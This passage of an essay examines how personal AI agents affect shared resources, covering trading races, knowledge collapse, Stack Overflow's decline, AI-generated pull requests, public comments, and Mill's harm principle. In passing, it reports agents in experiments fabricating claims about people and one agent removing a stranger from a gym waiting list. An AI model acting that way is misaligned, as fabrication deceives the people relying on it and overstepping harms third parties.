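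Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured this race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. The profit from a typical opportunity hardly changed, so traders had to be more than ten times as fast to earn the same amount. Budish and colleagues estimated that the opportunities in this one pair of investments were worth about $75 million a year. They proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price, so that arriving a little earlier would rarely matter.

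Other investors pay for the race. Some firms post standing offers to buy and sell, and they lose money when a faster trader accepts an offer that has just gone out of date. To cover these losses, they give everyone slightly worse prices. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill, 2022) found about one race per minute in each large company's shares on the London Stock Exchange, typically lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The paper estimated that ending these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in stock markets worldwide.

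These traders are firms with specialized equipment, and personal agents are far slower. But when a popular restaurant releases all its tables at a set time, they also go to whoever books first. Booking the tables at Julius' Castle in 90 milliseconds instead of 90 seconds would not let the restaurant seat more people.

### Useful contests

Some contests produce things that people want. If ten firms compete to design a better battery, nine may lose their money, but everyone can use the tenth firm's battery. Shops that compete on price give their customers cheaper goods. The $90 spent in Tullock's contest is a complete waste only if the spending benefits nobody but the rivals.

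Help with writing can also improve matching. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic help with job applications raised hiring. Cui and colleagues add that employers in that study were no less satisfied with the people they hired. The tool mainly corrected spelling and grammar, which may explain why the result differs from the one on Freelancer.com. Correcting applicants' English helps employers see what they can do, while a letter that a tool tailors in seconds suggests an interest that the applicant may not have.

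The benefits are probably largest for people who negotiate against a professional. A family may buy a home once in ten years, from a seller whose human agent negotiates sales every week. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an AI agent drawing on millions of past transactions could give every user the bargaining power of someone who trades often. Most people could never afford to hire a person to negotiate a phone contract or a repair bill, while the company usually already has trained staff.

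In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) want agents that act only for their users to be widely available. They call for broad public access to computing power and to capable models that the big platforms don't own. Without this access, they expect most people to rely on agents that serve the companies behind them.

Broad access to agents would greatly help a tenant whose landlord already has a lawyer, because only the tenant would gain a new representative. It would be less help to ten people applying for the same job. They would compete on more equal terms, but only one would get the job, and their combined efforts to win it could still use up most of its value.

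## Shared knowledge and public forums

Job applicants compete at one another's expense, but other kinds of effort help strangers. A programmer might spend an afternoon tracking down a rare bug to repair their own program, but if they describe the fix on a public forum, everyone who later hits the same bug can read it. If an agent repairs the program in two minutes, the programmer saves an afternoon and posts nothing. The next person with the bug then has one fewer answer to find, even though the programmer wasn't competing with them.

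People produce a lot of shared knowledge as a by-product of looking after themselves. Personal agents can reduce it by removing the contributions, as with the bug. They can also send so many contributions that the volunteers or officials who sort through them run out of time.

### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when the contributions stop. People in the model need two kinds of knowledge to decide well. General knowledge is the same for everyone, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms or one saver's retirement plans. In each period, everyone makes one guess about the general question and another about their own case. A guess succeeds if it falls within one unit of the truth.

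Let *X* be the precision of the general knowledge that everyone shares and *Y* the precision of one person's knowledge of their own case. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error.) *G*(*X*) is the probability that a guess with precision *X* succeeds. In the simplest version, a decision pays off only if both guesses succeed, so a person who puts in effort *e* can expect

*G*(*X*) · *G*(*Y*) − *e*^*α*/*α*.

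The last term is the cost of effort. Since *α* is above 1, each further hour costs more than the last.

Effort improves a person's knowledge of their own case and also adds a little to everyone's general knowledge. AI advice improves only the first of these. In suitable units,

*Y* = *Y*₀ + *e* + *τ*,

where *Y*₀ is what the person knows without trying and *τ* is the precision of the advice. One person's contribution to *X* is negligible, so people choose their effort only for what it does to *Y*. If good advice has already made *Y* high, further effort raises the chance of success by less, and people study less. More general knowledge has the opposite effect, because understanding your own case is worth more when you also understand the subject.

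General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and new software appear. The stock in the next period is

1 ÷ [1/(*X* + *k* · *e*) + *d*],

where *k* measures how well a community pools what its members learn and *d* is the uncertainty that change adds. The table applies these equations to invented values (*α* = 2, *Y*₀ = 1, *k* = 10 and *d* = 0.1) and shows where each community ends up in the long run.

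| How often the AI's advice alone is close enough | Learning effort, compared with no AI | General guess succeeds | Guess about own case succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| 68% | 46% | 89% | 85% | 76% |
| 92% | 11% | 75% | 96% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 0.3% | 37% | over 99% | 37% |

Moderately good advice makes people better off, because they gain more on their own cases than they lose in general knowledge. Once the advice is very good, improving it further adds almost nothing, while the loss of general knowledge spoils decisions that would otherwise have succeeded. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on *Y*₀, welfare rises to a single peak and then falls as advice improves. Yet in every row each person is right to take the advice, since refusing it would lower their own chances of success without changing general knowledge.

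Some knowledge survives even in the last row. Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "knowledge collapse" only for a state in which general knowledge and learning effort both settle at zero. The AI's advice on individual cases may still be excellent in that state, but it is useless to people who have no general knowledge to combine it with.

Whether this can happen at a realistic level of accuracy depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. In the model it equals 1/(*α* − 1), and the critical value is 4. When very little general knowledge is left and the stock halves, maintaining the smaller stock takes only a quarter of the effort. The reward for effort falls by a factor of √2, because *G*(*X*) is proportional to the square root of *X* when *X* is small. If the elasticity is 4, effort falls by a factor of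 (√2)⁴ = 4, which leaves exactly enough to maintain the smaller stock. At a higher elasticity, effort falls below what is needed and the stock shrinks toward zero, while at a lower one the stock recovers from any level above zero.

Above 4, a community therefore has a tipping point. It keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts above that point, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community ends up with none.

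### What the result depends on

An elasticity of 4 is very high, since it means that if the reward for learning halves, people do a sixteenth as much of it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the prediction of collapse depends on this number and that Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure it. They also expect the elasticity to vary, because doctors and engineers have licenses and reputations to protect and won't stop learning when a machine answers well. The milder result doesn't need a high elasticity, since general knowledge shrinks as advice improves even in the table, where the elasticity is only 1.

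The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already false in some fields. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures for all biologists to use, and AI systems also find new proofs in mathematics. When Acemoglu and colleagues add a fixed supply of AI-made knowledge, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero, though better personal advice still lowers it. But the supply probably won't stay fixed, because the same progress that improves the advice should help AI make discoveries. Kallel and El Louadi show in a simplified version of the model that the stock can then grow. The pessimistic result is more plausible for knowledge that is slow to check, such as how well a treatment works over ten years, than for proofs that a computer can verify.

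AI can also help people pool what they already know. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling always raises welfare. But if more accurate AI improves both advice and pooling, general knowledge still vanishes in the limit unless pooling improves fast enough.

The result depends on other assumptions too. In the model, the right pill would be worthless to a patient who doesn't know how it works, but a real patient can recover without knowing. The model also assumes that people contribute to general knowledge only through their own learning, but an agent that has just fixed a bug could write up the fix for a forum in seconds. If public contributions fall only half as fast as effort in percentage terms, the critical elasticity rises from 4 to 8. People might also use the time they save to work on harder problems and publish what they find. And they can go back to studying when the advice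 fails them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that this is enough to reverse the pessimistic result in a related model of people who copy from AI.

### Questions that programmers stopped asking

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, is the best-documented case of people contributing less. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives counts from the site's own database:

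| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow's decline has causes other than AI. Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions was already falling before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that the site's moderators went on strike in 2023. Many newcomers had also found the site unfriendly for years. The best early estimate of AI's effect compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT wasn't officially available. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) reports that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Nobody has made an equally careful estimate for the much larger fall since then, but it would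 be hard to explain without AI. The site lost about 39% of its yearly questions in the six years before 2023 and about 92% in the three years after 2022.

The loss of some questions does little harm. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sorted a sample of questions about Python programming by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where the archive already had plenty of answers.

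Han and colleagues base their conclusion that complex knowledge persists on shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the Python shares hold for the whole site, programmers posted about 17,000 advanced questions a month in 2022 and fewer than 2,000 in December 2025, a fall of roughly 90%. These are the questions whose answers other people are least likely to find elsewhere.

*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarizes research finding that the earlier decline was also concentrated among newer users, while experienced members stayed active. Similarly, *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) cites a study in which views and edits on Wikipedia fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT would generate.

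None of this proves that programmers as a group know less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may now take place in private chats and company wikis. The public can't read those, so it has lost something either way, but AI companies may still learn from some of them. Researchers have not yet observed the model's most distinctive prediction, that AI advice itself will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing.

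### Volunteers who review software

Volunteer-run open-source software projects have the opposite problem, because AI brings them more contributions than they can use. Anyone can propose a change to the program, called a pull request, and a few maintainers decide whether to merge it. Contributors get a better program and something to show employers. Writing a plausible change used to require some knowledge of the project, which limited the number of bad ones. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* includes pull requests and public comments on regulations in its list of 50 cases of such friction.

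*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million pull requests to 294 widely used projects. In 2025 the projects received 6.8% more pull requests than the trend from the previous two years predicted, or about 520 extra a week across all the projects. Maintainers merged a smaller share, and the drop was largest for people who contributed only once to a project. Maintainers merged roughly 40% of these contributors' pull requests instead of the predicted 50%, a relative drop of 18%.

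One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and regular contributors sent nearly all the rest, which doesn't fit the usual account of strangers flooding projects with junk. The figures include no comparison group of projects without AI, so other changes in 2025 could explain part of the difference. Projects also varied widely around the average. At Kibana, a data-display tool, weekly pull requests rose from 364 to 545 in a year.

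In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop" or something similar. They found 1,786 for 2026, up to the end of July. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to 342 in May and then stayed near that level. Contributors disclosed using AI in only 14% of cases.

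Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any, and two projects accounted for 42% of the total. The search misses every bad pull request that a maintainer closed without using one of these words, so the true number is certainly higher, perhaps much higher. Some of the increase may also come from maintainers adopting the label. Maintainers can also be wrong about which changes came from AI, since some gave no better reason than that the code looked AI-generated.

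The damage is clearest at the cURL project, which makes a tool for transferring data and paid rewards for reports of security flaws. Maintainers used to find a real flaw in about one of every six reports they read. After AI-written reports began arriving, they found one in every 20 to 30. They ended the rewards in January 2026.

Other projects now accept changes only from people they have invited. This saves reviewers' time now but may leave the project with fewer maintainers later, because some of today's newcomers would have become maintainers. Afroz and colleagues report that many maintainers used to enjoy correcting beginners' mistakes, but one now feels that "we are doing free work for robots to validate their code". In a survey of 229 people who work on open-source software, 71% said they would probably close suspicious submissions without reviewing them, while only 34% would probably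 bring in more reviewers.

### Comments on public rules

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle such comments in government, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law requires agencies to consider the arguments, not how many people sent them. They add that only a few comments in a very large batch may contain anything that helps officials improve a rule. A consultation provides everyone with this information and some assurance that an official has read it. For example, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, searched 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI regulations for the studies and other evidence that people had submitted to regulators.

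Comment counts are poor evidence of what AI has done. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the main federal website for public comments, could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad tried this on one proposal and raised its count from 310 to more than a million (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Journalists reported 500,000 comments on new rules for federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. Few proposals attract more than 100,000 comments, but these rules were also unusually controversial.

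Organized campaigns are a separate problem from personal agents. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials receiving large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy. A personal agent might write a similar comment against a wind farm, but it would be helping a real resident object.

The evidence of ordinary people using AI in public consultations is better outside the United States. The collection by Schmitz and colleagues includes environmental reviews in Germany, local development plans in Britain and Japan's national energy plan. In all three, the number of comments rose, and the comments became longer or more complex. Authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed some responses in batches, and those in Japan also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. Dismissing responses in batches could exclude comments that people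 wrote themselves.

### More voices and limited attention

The same tools let people take part who could not before. A resident who works nights or doesn't write the official language well can now ask an agent to explain a 300-page plan and turn a complaint about flooding into a proper objection. Schmitz and colleagues find that most of the surges they studied came from ordinary people acting in good faith. They also note that forms and fees put off poorer and less digitally skilled people most, so the old barriers kept out some good submissions as well as weak ones. Beginners in software also benefit if AI helps them make a first useful contribution.

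Whether everyone gains from the extra material depends on how much of it is new and how officials read it. Suppose officials can read 1,000 comments on a plan. If 1,000 people comment and 50 of them each make a different useful point, officials find all 50 points. Agents then raise the total to 5,000 comments, 100 of which each make a different useful point. If officials still read 1,000, chosen at random, they can expect to find only 20 of those points.

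Software could change this result by grouping comments that make the same argument, so that officials read each argument once. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes this for federal agencies and suggests that they publish how they weigh different kinds of comments. If the grouping worked perfectly, officials in the example would find all 100 points. But software might merge an unusual local observation with a common complaint that uses similar words, and the people with unusual observations are the ones officials most need to hear from.

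Counting submissions isn't enough to show which effect is larger. For software projects, researchers would need to know how many useful changes maintainers get per hour of reviewing, and how many newcomers using AI are still contributing a year later. For shared knowledge, Kallel and El Louadi suggest following groups that get AI assistants at different times and measuring what their members publish across several sites, so that a move from one forum to another isn't counted as a loss. Governments could run a more direct test by choosing similar towns that are consulting on local plans and offering residents in half of them an AI assistant. They could compare how many different points officials acted on in each town, and how many of those points came from first-time commenters.

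## What Mill's harm principle covers

A town could stop diners from holding spare tables by limiting everyone to one booking a night. The limit would restrict many people who have done nothing we would ordinarily call wrong, so the town would need a good reason for it. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill accepts only one reason for coercing a competent adult, "to prevent harm to others", and says the adult's own good isn't enough.

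Mill excluded children from the principle's protection, along with whole societies that he considered backward. He thought despotism was legitimate in those societies if it improved the people living under it. The principle restricts the public as well as the government, because he counted "the moral coercion of public opinion" as a form of control alongside legal penalties. He thought social pressure could be worse than many kinds of political oppression, since it reaches further into people's lives and leaves fewer ways to escape.

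Advice, warnings and persuasion are not coercion in this sense. People may also avoid someone whose conduct they dislike, though Mill says they have no right "to parade the avoidance". A restaurant's regulars may tell a friend that holding three tables is greedy. But if they organize a campaign to shame the friend into stopping, they need to show harm to others, as a court would before imposing a fine.

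Once someone's conduct damages other people's interests, Mill writes, "society has jurisdiction over it", but whether society should interfere still depends on whether doing so would make people better off overall. It might not, because the person may behave better when left alone, or because trying to control them may do more damage than it prevents. In such cases, Mill wants the person's own conscience to take the place of the law and judge them all the more strictly. This safeguard may be weaker when an agent does the booking, because a diner who never sees the spare holds won't feel guilty about them.

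### Self-regarding acts

Mill protects conduct that "affects only himself", meaning the person acting, or that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". He uses "only himself" to mean "directly, and in the first instance", since whatever affects one person may go on to affect others. An act is self-regarding if it directly affects only the interests of the person who does it, or affects the interests of others only with their consent. Asking an agent to plan a diet or keep a household budget is self-regarding.

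Critics have doubted that any act affects only one person. The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen wrote in 1874 that the distinction between acts that affect only oneself and acts that affect others was "altogether fallacious and unfounded". Saunders's *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* discusses a reply by John Rees, who counted only effects on other people's interests. For example, my diet may annoy you without damaging your interests. Saunders adds that even if Stephen were right, the principle would still protect acts that affect others only with their consent.

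C. L. Ten, in *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, argues that Mill doesn't count other people's disapproval as harm at all, not even as a slight harm that freedom outweighs. If he did, a large and angry enough majority could always justify suppressing a minority.

Much of what personal agents do is not self-regarding, even on this generous definition. A request for a quote directly affects the plumber who spends twenty minutes answering it. Plumbers who advertise presumably consent to inquiries, but perhaps not to being one of twenty firms that an agent contacts for the same small job. A restaurant agrees to each booking, but its consent is hardly "undeceived" if the agent already plans to cancel two bookings out of three, and the diners who can't find a table as a result haven't consented at all.

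### Injury to nobody in particular

Mill expected readers to object to the aggregate effect of private conduct. He imagines a critic arguing that people who ruin their health or waste their money also let down everyone who depends on them, and that "if such conduct were very frequent", hardly any offense would do more damage.

Mill argues that some conduct that looks private breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to somebody else. If a man drinks away the money he owes, society may punish him for failing to pay, but not for drinking. He would be just as guilty if he had put the money into a sound investment. Mill would not punish people simply for being drunk, but he would punish a police officer for being drunk on duty. In general, he withdraws protection from conduct that causes "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public.

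Mill calls the remaining kind of injury "constructive injury". Conduct causes only this kind if it breaches no specific duty to the public and causes no "perceptible hurt to any assignable individual" except the person acting. Mill thinks society can bear this inconvenience "for the sake of the greater good of human freedom".

The programmer who fixes a bug with an agent and posts nothing fits this description well. Programmers don't owe the forum an answer, and nobody can name a person whom one missing post has hurt. Mill also says that society shouldn't punish people for failing to provide benefits that it has no right to demand. He would presumably have left programmers free to stop posting, even knowing how sharply new questions on Stack Overflow would fall. The plumber's case is different, because each request for a quote takes up a noticeable amount of an identifiable person's time.

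The crowded inbox and the restaurant town are harder to classify. One user's extra messages take a small fraction of a reply from each of the other users. We could name these people, but each one's loss is too small to notice.

In the restaurant town, people notice that they have no table, but they can't trace the loss to any one diner. If half the parties use agents and one diner gives up two spare tables, the agents are still trying to hold more tables than the town has, so no additional party gets a table. Each diner's spare bookings therefore hurt no assignable individual. Together, though, the spare bookings leave half the parties without a table while most of the tables stand empty, which looks like definite damage to the public.

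Mill's text supports both conclusions. If we judge each diner separately, the spare bookings are constructive injuries that society should bear, but if we judge the practice as a whole, it does definite damage and loses its protection. Mill doesn't explain which to judge. His examples don't help much, because drunkenness and extravagance harm other people only by first harming the person who indulges in them. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg later called harms that build up from many small acts "accumulative harms."

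Jacobson (2000), in *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society*, reads Mill as accepting that constructive injuries can be real, but holding that society should tolerate them because preventing them would mean taking over each person's task of working out how to live. This is a strong reason to leave people's drinking or religion alone, but a weak reason to let a diner hold two tables they don't intend to use, since the diner could give these up without changing anything they care about.

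### Losing a fair contest

Chapter V of *On Liberty* considers people who gain at the expense of others. Mill writes that anyone who succeeds in "an overcrowded profession, or in a competitive examination" benefits from other people's "wasted exertion and their disappointment". But society gives the losers no legal or moral right to protection from this kind of loss, because people in general do better if everyone can pursue their aims without worrying about causing it. Society should step in only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

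An applicant whose agent writes the best of 63 letters for a job therefore owes nothing to the other 62 applicants, and the traveler who misses the last $200 seat has no complaint. But if the applicant's agent invents work experience, the applicant has won by fraud. This is a realistic worry, since agents in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues often made up claims about people. Andrew's agent also went beyond fair competition when it removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list.

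Philosophers disagree about why the losers have no claim. In a later paper, *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Saunders argues that losing a contest is a real harm. Mill uses the example to show that harm doesn't always justify interference, which it could only do if the losers were harmed. On this view, society has the right to interfere but does better not to. Jacobson thinks a fair competitor's success gives society no reason to interfere, because the winner acted within their rights. These rights also rest on the general interest, but Mill defends them for competition as a whole instead of weighing each contest.

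The disagreement matters if agents make contests more wasteful. When rivals use up most of a prize's value competing for it, a reader who agrees with Saunders can argue directly that leaving the contest alone no longer serves the general interest, while one who agrees with Jacobson would have to argue for different rights in such contests. Saunders's interpretation better fits the opening of the passage, where Mill discusses "damage" that doesn't justify interference, and Jacobson's better fits the end, where Mill discusses the losers' rights.

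Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, asks why society should treat losses from competition differently from other harms. In one example, Ann makes her living selling apples at a weekly market until a company starts selling cheap pears next to her and puts her out of business. In another, a drug company dumps waste in a river, which damages the livers of villagers downstream. Most people would let the state stop only the polluter. The usual defense of this distinction is that price changes, unlike pollution, don't waste resources. Endörfer replies that if efficiency can excuse the harm to Ann, it will also rule out state action against many harms outside markets.

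Kogelmann and Carroll, in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, disagree with him and take Mill's principle to cover only violations of rights. Saunders objects that this is too narrow, because Mill lets public opinion punish some hurtful acts that violate nobody's rights. But even if Kogelmann and Carroll are right about Ann, the efficiency defense doesn't excuse everything agents do in markets. The pear company's customers gain what Ann loses, but nobody gains when a restaurant table stays empty all evening.

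### Trade as a social act

Mill's next example in *On Liberty* is trade, which he calls "a social act" because selling goods to the public affects other people's interests. He concludes that society has jurisdiction over it. He supports free trade because he thinks it gives people cheaper and better goods, and he keeps this argument separate from the case for individual liberty. He writes that restrictions on trade are wrong "solely because they do not really produce the results" that people want from them. He has no objection in principle to rules against adulterated goods or dangerous workplaces.

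Trade therefore falls outside the sphere that Mill protects. A freelancer's agent that bids for fifty jobs is trading, and so is an iLands agent that offers to write stories for a few dollars. Society may limit how many offers such agents send if the limit would do more good than harm.

Most personal agents act for buyers, however, and Mill gives buyers more protection than sellers. He objects to bans on alcohol and on importing opium into China because they aim to stop people from getting something they want, which infringes the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. Jacobson's explanation is that the seller mainly wants a profit and can pursue it in other ways, while what the buyer wants may be part of how they choose to live.

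A ban on eating out would therefore need a much stronger defense than a limit of one booking a night. The limit isn't meant to keep anyone from having dinner, and in the imaginary town it would leave enough tables for everybody. Mill accepted more trouble than this for people buying poison, since he would let the law require sellers to record each buyer's name, address and purpose. He thought this would hardly hinder honest buyers. By the same reasoning, a booking site could require agents to name their users.

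Agents also write things that have nothing to do with trade, such as comments on local plans. Jacobson argues that Mill protects every opinion completely but doesn't protect every act of expressing one. In Mill's example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but society may punish someone who delivers it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. On this reading, a council couldn't refuse comments for opposing a wind farm. It could probably limit each resident to one submission, since residents could still express any opinion.

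### Frank's objection

The economist Robert Frank thinks competition for position often does the kind of harm Mill had in mind. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), he gives the example of job candidates who start wearing expensive suits to interviews. Other candidates now make a worse impression, so they have to buy better suits too or accept a lower chance of getting the job. Once everyone has bought a better suit, their chances are the same as before and they have all spent more. Frank calls such effects positional externalities and argues that many of them "appear to meet Mill's test".

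Frank argues that when richer families buy bigger houses, families who earn slightly less do the same, and so on down the income scale. His argument doesn't depend on envy, because a family in the United States that wants an average school for its children usually has to live in an area with average house prices. The median new house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to over 2,300 in 2000, although the median family's income hardly changed.

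Frank and two colleagues also compared 181 American school districts. They divided the income of a family near the top, at the 95th percentile, by that of the median family. Districts with a ratio one unit higher had median house prices about $38,000 higher on average, even after adjustment for median income, school spending and the share of retired people. This is a large difference, since median prices averaged just under $125,000. But a comparison of districts in a single year can't show that inequality raised the prices. A good location, for example, may both attract high earners and make houses expensive.

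In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *The Darwin Economy* (2011), Frank said that he has "a rather more expansive notion" of harm to others than most of his libertarian friends. He borrowed an example from Thomas Schelling. When hockey players are free to choose, they skate without helmets because this gives them a slight advantage, but they vote, often unanimously, for a rule that makes everyone wear one. Mill made a similar argument about hours of labor in another book.

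The passage on competition in *On Liberty* can serve as a reply to Frank. It covers anyone "preferred to another in any contest for an object which both desire", which includes the candidate in the expensive suit. Mill also mentions the losers' "wasted exertion", so he hadn't overlooked the waste that Frank emphasizes. He would not have let society punish a candidate for buying a better suit or an applicant for buying a better agent.

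This reply doesn't rule out changing the contest for everyone. Mill leaves competitors alone because he thinks competition serves the general interest, but a contest in which everyone's extra spending cancels out may not serve it. Frank accepts that harm alone doesn't justify interference, since preventing it may do greater harm. If Saunders is right about the passage, Frank and Mill disagree mainly about the harms and benefits of interference. If Jacobson is right, Frank can't base his case on harm to the losers, but he could still defend limits on trade by pointing to their results.

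The hockey players' vote is a further justification, because the rule gives all of them what they want. Agent users may not agree so easily. In the contest among ten rivals, once all ten had paid for an agent, they would all be better off with a rule against agents. But the first rival to get an agent gains far more than the others and would vote against the rule.

### Whom society may restrain

Suppose the town decides that spare bookings do enough harm to justify a deposit on every table. Half the parties have never held a spare table, so it isn't obvious that the town may make them pay too. Saunders describes two readings of Mill that give different answers. D. G. Brown's harm-causation reading (1972) allows society to interfere only with conduct that itself harms others. David Lyons's harm-prevention reading (1979) allows it to interfere with any conduct if doing so prevents harm to others.

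Mill supports the first reading when he writes that the conduct society wants to deter must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else". But he also lets society compel people to testify in court, share in the common defense and save lives, because he thinks people can cause harm by doing nothing. This explanation seems strained in a case C. L. Ten discusses, where someone pushes a man into the water and a bystander lets him drown. The bystander didn't cause the drowning, but a law requiring people to help could have prevented it.

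In 2024, Mark Tunick defended a strict version of the first reading, on which society may restrain only the immediate cause of a harm. He relied on Mill's 1870 testimony about the Contagious Diseases Acts, under which the state examined prostitutes for infections. Mill objected that the men who passed infections to innocent people went unexamined. Saunders points out that Mill objected to singling out the women, and said that if the state examined anyone, it should examine the men as well. In an 1868 letter, Mill also called for stronger action against people who receive stolen goods, because without them there could be no professional thieves. Saunders concludes that Mill didn't limit interference to immediate causes. He leaves open whether society may interfere with someone who played no part in causing the harm.

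Jacobson thinks that Brown and Lyons both give up more of Mill's liberalism than these examples require, because not every compulsion infringes liberty. A ban on gambling infringes liberty in Mill's sense because it stops someone from ever living as a gambler, whereas a court summons only stops them from playing poker on the day they must appear. By this standard, having to pay a restaurant deposit is a minor matter, since hardly anyone's way of life depends on booking for free. C. L. Ten argues similarly that Mill limits society's reasons for interfering, not the kinds of conduct it may interrupt. The state may make a man stop fishing to save someone from drowning, but not because people disapprove of fishing.

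Even on the harm-causation reading, the town could probably ban spare bookings. Saunders notes that a sensible version of this reading would let the law prohibit a type of act that tends to cause harm, including harmless instances. But whether spare bookings tend to cause harm depends on how many people make them. In the imaginary town, everyone can still get a table while few parties use agents, so the principle could protect a spare booking at first and let the town restrict the same booking once more parties use agents.

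The harm-prevention reading would also let the town collect deposits from people who have never held a spare table. It could let the town impose duties on the companies that provide the agents, although those companies don't book tables for themselves. The harm-causation reading might allow these duties too if it covers everyone who contributes to a harm, as receivers of stolen goods contribute to theft.

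But preventing harm doesn't justify every sacrifice. John Harris imagined a lottery that kills a healthy person chosen at random and uses their organs to save two or more patients. It would prevent more deaths than it caused, but C. L. Ten doubts that Mill would have accepted it. In Mill's examples of compulsory help, the helper loses little and prevents a grave harm, such as a death. A deposit costs little too, but the harm it prevents, a missed dinner, isn't grave. The case for burdening people who have hurt nobody is stronger when congestion delays something essential, such as a court's decision about someone's welfare benefits.

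## Harm from acts that are harmless alone

One car doesn't emit enough exhaust to make anyone ill, but a city full of cars can. Feinberg called this an accumulative harm. Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, describes it as harm to a person that results from many people's actions, when no single person's action is enough to cause it.

The missed dinners in the restaurant town fit this definition. One diner's two spare bookings can't leave anyone without a table when the town has 100 tables to spare, but a hundred diners' spare bookings can. The definition leaves open whether each act does a little harm or none. An act that can't cause a harm alone can still make it slightly worse, as one more car may on a smoggy day. Philosophers disagree about which acts do this, and the answer affects what an agent's user owes to strangers.

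### Why rights don't help

If one factory poisons a stream, the rights of the villagers who drink from it give them a claim against that factory. But Kernohan argues that rights can't justify protecting people from pollution that is both accumulative and public (affecting everyone in the area).

The argument covers two kinds of theories of rights. In H. L. A. Hart's theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, including the power to waive it. In the theories of David Lyons and Joseph Raz, rights protect people's interests, roughly by giving others duties to respect those interests.

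Traffic raises a problem for both accounts of rights. If every resident had a right against exhaust and could choose whether to waive it, a driver would need everyone's permission, and a single refusal could keep every car off the road. A resident's interest in healthy air is important, but it doesn't obviously give any particular driver a duty to stay at home, since the air would be just as unhealthy without that car. Similarly, a family that can't get a restaurant table has an interest in eating out, but it is hard to say which diner owes them a table.

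Kernohan concludes that regulation should aim to prevent harm to people's interests instead of protecting their rights. If he is right, and Mill's principle covers only violations of rights, as Kogelmann and Carroll believe, the principle gives society no ground for restricting accumulative pollution. That would be a strange result for a rule about preventing harm, and it counts against their reading.

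### The harmless torturers

The British philosopher Derek Parfit invented the standard test case, the Harmless Torturers, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a simplified version, a machine gives a victim electric shocks, and each of a thousand torturers turns its dial up by one notch. One notch changes the current so little that the victim can't feel the difference, but a thousand notches cause agony. Each torturer can argue as follows:

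1. To find out what my act does, compare what happens if I turn the dial with what happens if I don't, while everyone else acts the same.
2. The victim's pain is the same either way.
3. So my act doesn't harm the victim.
4. If my act doesn't harm the victim, the victim's pain gives me no reason to refrain.
5. So the victim's pain gives me no reason to refrain.

Each of the thousand torturers can, it seems, truthfully say that their own act did no harm, while the victim is in agony. A person whose agent sends a twentieth request for a quote or holds a third restaurant table can make the same argument, though the harm here is a crowded inbox or a town with no free tables.

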